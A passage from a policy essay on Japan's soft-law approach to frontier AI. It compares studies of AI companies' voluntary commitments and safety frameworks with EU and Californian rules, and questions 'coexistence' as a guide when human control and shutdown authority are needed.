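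According to Kyodo, the November outline deals directly with this kind of behaviour. However, a model still in testing may fall outside the law for the same reason as the model in the example above. If it entered a Japanese company's network, the company would have no contract with the developer and might not know whom to ask.

### What companies did with earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 16 AI companies kept the voluntary commitments drawn up in 2023. The G7 took much of the Hiroshima code from these commitments, so the study is the closest available test of the code itself. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then looked for evidence in what the companies had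 published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed a year after the first companies. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

A company scored zero if the researchers found too little public evidence, so it may still have acted. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the higher-scoring companies acted because of their promises. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and might have done much the same without their commitments to the White House.

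Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI studied what companies promise rather than what they do. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

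The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark was demanding for such a young industry. But a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so many of the gaps were avoidable. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most made almost no commitment to look for unknown risks, the software version of the "open-texture risk" that worried robot researchers in 2009. Plans for dealing with a loss of control mostly described future research.

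The frameworks were also weak on who would overrule a manager rushing to release a model. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies often wrote only that they "may consider" pausing development. Several measured their own risk against their competitors', and if every company did this, standards could fall across the industry without any of them breaking its commitments.

Companies can also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of safety frameworks to see which changes developers disclosed. Anthropic, for example, removed a commitment to delete model weights in certain circumstances. It announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention this one. An earlier text also described independent checks of its risk assessments, sample audits and regular tests by outside experts, while a later companion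 document says only that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

Such revisions can be justified, since a company that binds itself alone may fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable in the current environment. This is an honest argument, but it also supports common rules, because it means that a careful company cannot sustain the strictest promises by itself.

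*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates voluntary commitments by frontier developers as "failing" on four of six measures of governance and "strained" on the other two. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI in medicine as adequate or strong on five of the six. It objects mainly that the developers define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. The developers also choose the scope of their policies and use the same policies everywhere, so a Japanese ministry has no more say in them than any other outsider.

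None of these studies measures how often voluntary promises prevented harm, which would be the most useful figure but is probably impossible to obtain. Their findings are still fairly consistent. Companies, especially the largest, do a good deal voluntarily, but they do least where the work is expensive, secret or likely to delay a release.

### Thresholds and fines in Europe and California

The European Union and California have made some of these promises enforceable. The table compares their laws with the Japanese outline, using figures that officials gave the Japanese working group. 日本時事新聞 reported the figures.

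| | EU AI Act | California's law | Japan's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 operations | Highly capable models with enough use in Japan, no figures yet |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Take safety measures, report serious harm and answer questions |
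| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros | $1 million | No official figure |

The European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers was due to follow a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026. In November 2026, the Japanese working group still described both the European and Californian rules as imposing duties on developers. The maximum European fine in the table is lower than the 7 percent of turnover mentioned earlier because the 7 percent applies to banned uses of AI.

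Because the Californian threshold is ten times the European one, a developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would come under the European rules but not the Californian ones. Both thresholds could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently, as Japan's panels had pointed out.

The fines differ even more. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, 3 percent is 600 million euros. A fine of a million dollars would hardly affect its decision to release a model. Repeated violations would add up, though, and a public case could embarrass the company.

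Stelling and colleagues explain that a large developer in California can be fined for violating its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. California's approach is close to Japan's preference for letting companies choose their own methods, but if a company can be punished for breaking a promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. The European code of practice reduces this problem by specifying what a framework should contain.

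In the example of the model that can break into networks, a developer that had signed the European code would have to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But neither Europe nor California requires a regulator to approve a model before release. The main advantage of the European and Californian rules over Japan's present system is that a public authority is more likely to know about the danger and, in Europe, can act on it.

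Japan may benefit from these laws without copying them. If the developer improves its safeguards for Europe, it will probably use the same ones in Japan, since maintaining a less safe version for one country would cost extra. Japanese officials would still depend on foreign regulators to notice the problem and share what they know.

### What Japan gains by asking

The best argument for Japan's approach is its speed. MIC and METI revised the AI Guidelines for Business three times in two years, while the EU needed more than three years to pass its AI Act and then began to simplify it. Officials can write to a company the day they hear of a problem. Issuing an order takes longer because someone must first establish that the law applies and that the company has breached its duty.

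Voluntary cooperation may also produce better information. Engineers speak more freely to officials who cannot punish their employer, while a statutory report may contain only what a lawyer thinks is necessary. The early access that the American institute obtained by agreement supports this argument, but the refusals that Japan's own investigation met count against it. Strengthening the Japan AISI might do more to secure early access than a larger fine would.

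Even with orders, Japan would have only limited power over foreign laboratories. Transformer's *Japan’s unusual approach to AI policy* suggests that Japan could have unexpected leverage as a large customer, because companies that want to sell there will have to respect social expectations. This is plausible for OpenAI, which promotes AI as a way to add more than 100 trillion yen to Japan's economy. That leverage would not restrain a company that publishes its weights and never seeks Japanese customers.

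Social pressure can work quickly when the person responsible is easy to find and the objection is easy to understand. Transformer describes a student in Japan who made an AI application that could supposedly identify autism from photos and had to remove it after a public backlash. But the public cannot react to a hidden weakness in a frontier model until someone exploits it.

Japan is short of workers, so the risk of driving AI models away is a serious concern. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises a review in which Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama argue that the urgent problem for Japan was what it would lose if AI went unused. If a leading developer withdrew, Japanese banks could lose a tool for finding their own security flaws while criminals abroad kept using it. The government is aware of the problem, and Kyodo reported that it would have to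 work out how to protect Japanese users' interests if it regulated American developers.

But this is mainly an argument against unusual or expensive rules. A developer that already tests for cyber risks and reports to the EU would have little reason to leave Japan over a similar requirement, particularly if Japan accepted the same report. Anthropic asked for this kind of recognition in November. A developer would be more likely to leave if Japan demanded its own tests or a long wait before release.

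Even sympathetic experts see limits to the voluntary approach. Kyoko Yoshinaga, who helped draft Japan's AI guidelines for business, defended soft law to Transformer but thought artificial general intelligence would require tougher regulation. Wang and Yokoyama likewise warn that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare, high-impact events. Companies' concern for their reputations is little help when a single failure could be disastrous.

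### Does coexistence help?

Making coexistence a policy aim draws attention to how people live with machines. A designer who takes that aim seriously will ask whether an elderly patient understands a robot's instructions, whether a nurse can refuse its suggestion and what happens when a child gives it an order. These questions are easy to overlook when listing catastrophic risks, and they matter more as people give AI agents access to their calendars, messages and money.

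Trust is a particular problem in Japan. In cross-national surveys described by KeAi Publishing, Japanese respondents were among the best at answering factual questions about AI but the least confident in their own understanding. Wang and Yokoyama conclude that people in Japan are reluctant to trust AI rather than unwilling to accept it. Designers who aim to explain their systems and listen to users could reduce this reluctance, but it would be a mistake to increase trust in models whose safety nobody has established.

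Coexistence is a poor guide to misuse because the word suggests that people and machines need to get along. When a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, the conflict is between people, and the model may be working as helpfully as the criminal wants. To protect the bank, the provider needs to refuse some customers, and the state may need to order it to do so.

The idea of living in harmony with AI can also hide disagreements over who benefits. A hospital owner, a nurse and a patient may all want this harmony but disagree about whether AI should replace night staff. James Wright made a similar criticism of Japan's AI ethics. Frontier models raise this problem on a larger scale, because a foreign company may profit from an early release while people in Japan bear part of the risk.

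Loss of control is even harder to reconcile with coexistence. Hiroki Habuka, writing for CSIS, contrasts the European view of AI as strictly a human tool with a Japanese acceptance of a "horizontal relationship between humans and AI". He sees this difference in the law, since the EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI and Japan has no such general duty. He considers neither view inherently more correct.

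That may be right for a café robot, but people need to be able to overrule a model that can break into other companies' servers, whatever their culture's attitude to machines. The cultural explanation is also doubtful, given the survey results on robots and the description of AI as a tool in Japan's own Social Principles.

Japan's wish to use more AI explains at least as well why it has no oversight duty. Since 2021 the government has been revising "analog regulations", older rules that required people to inspect something in person or be present on site. By the end of May 2025 it had changed 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions it had identified, according to CSIS. These changes will save a great deal of pointless work, but Habuka points out that the revised rules do not specify which AI systems are good enough to replace a person, or who is liable if a system fails.

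If an AI system inspects bridges, an official who starts from coexistence might ask whether the public will accept it, while one who starts from control would ask who notices when it is wrong and who has the authority to shut it down. Both concerns are reasonable in that case, but only the second would help officials decide what to do when a developer has just found that its model can attack a bank.
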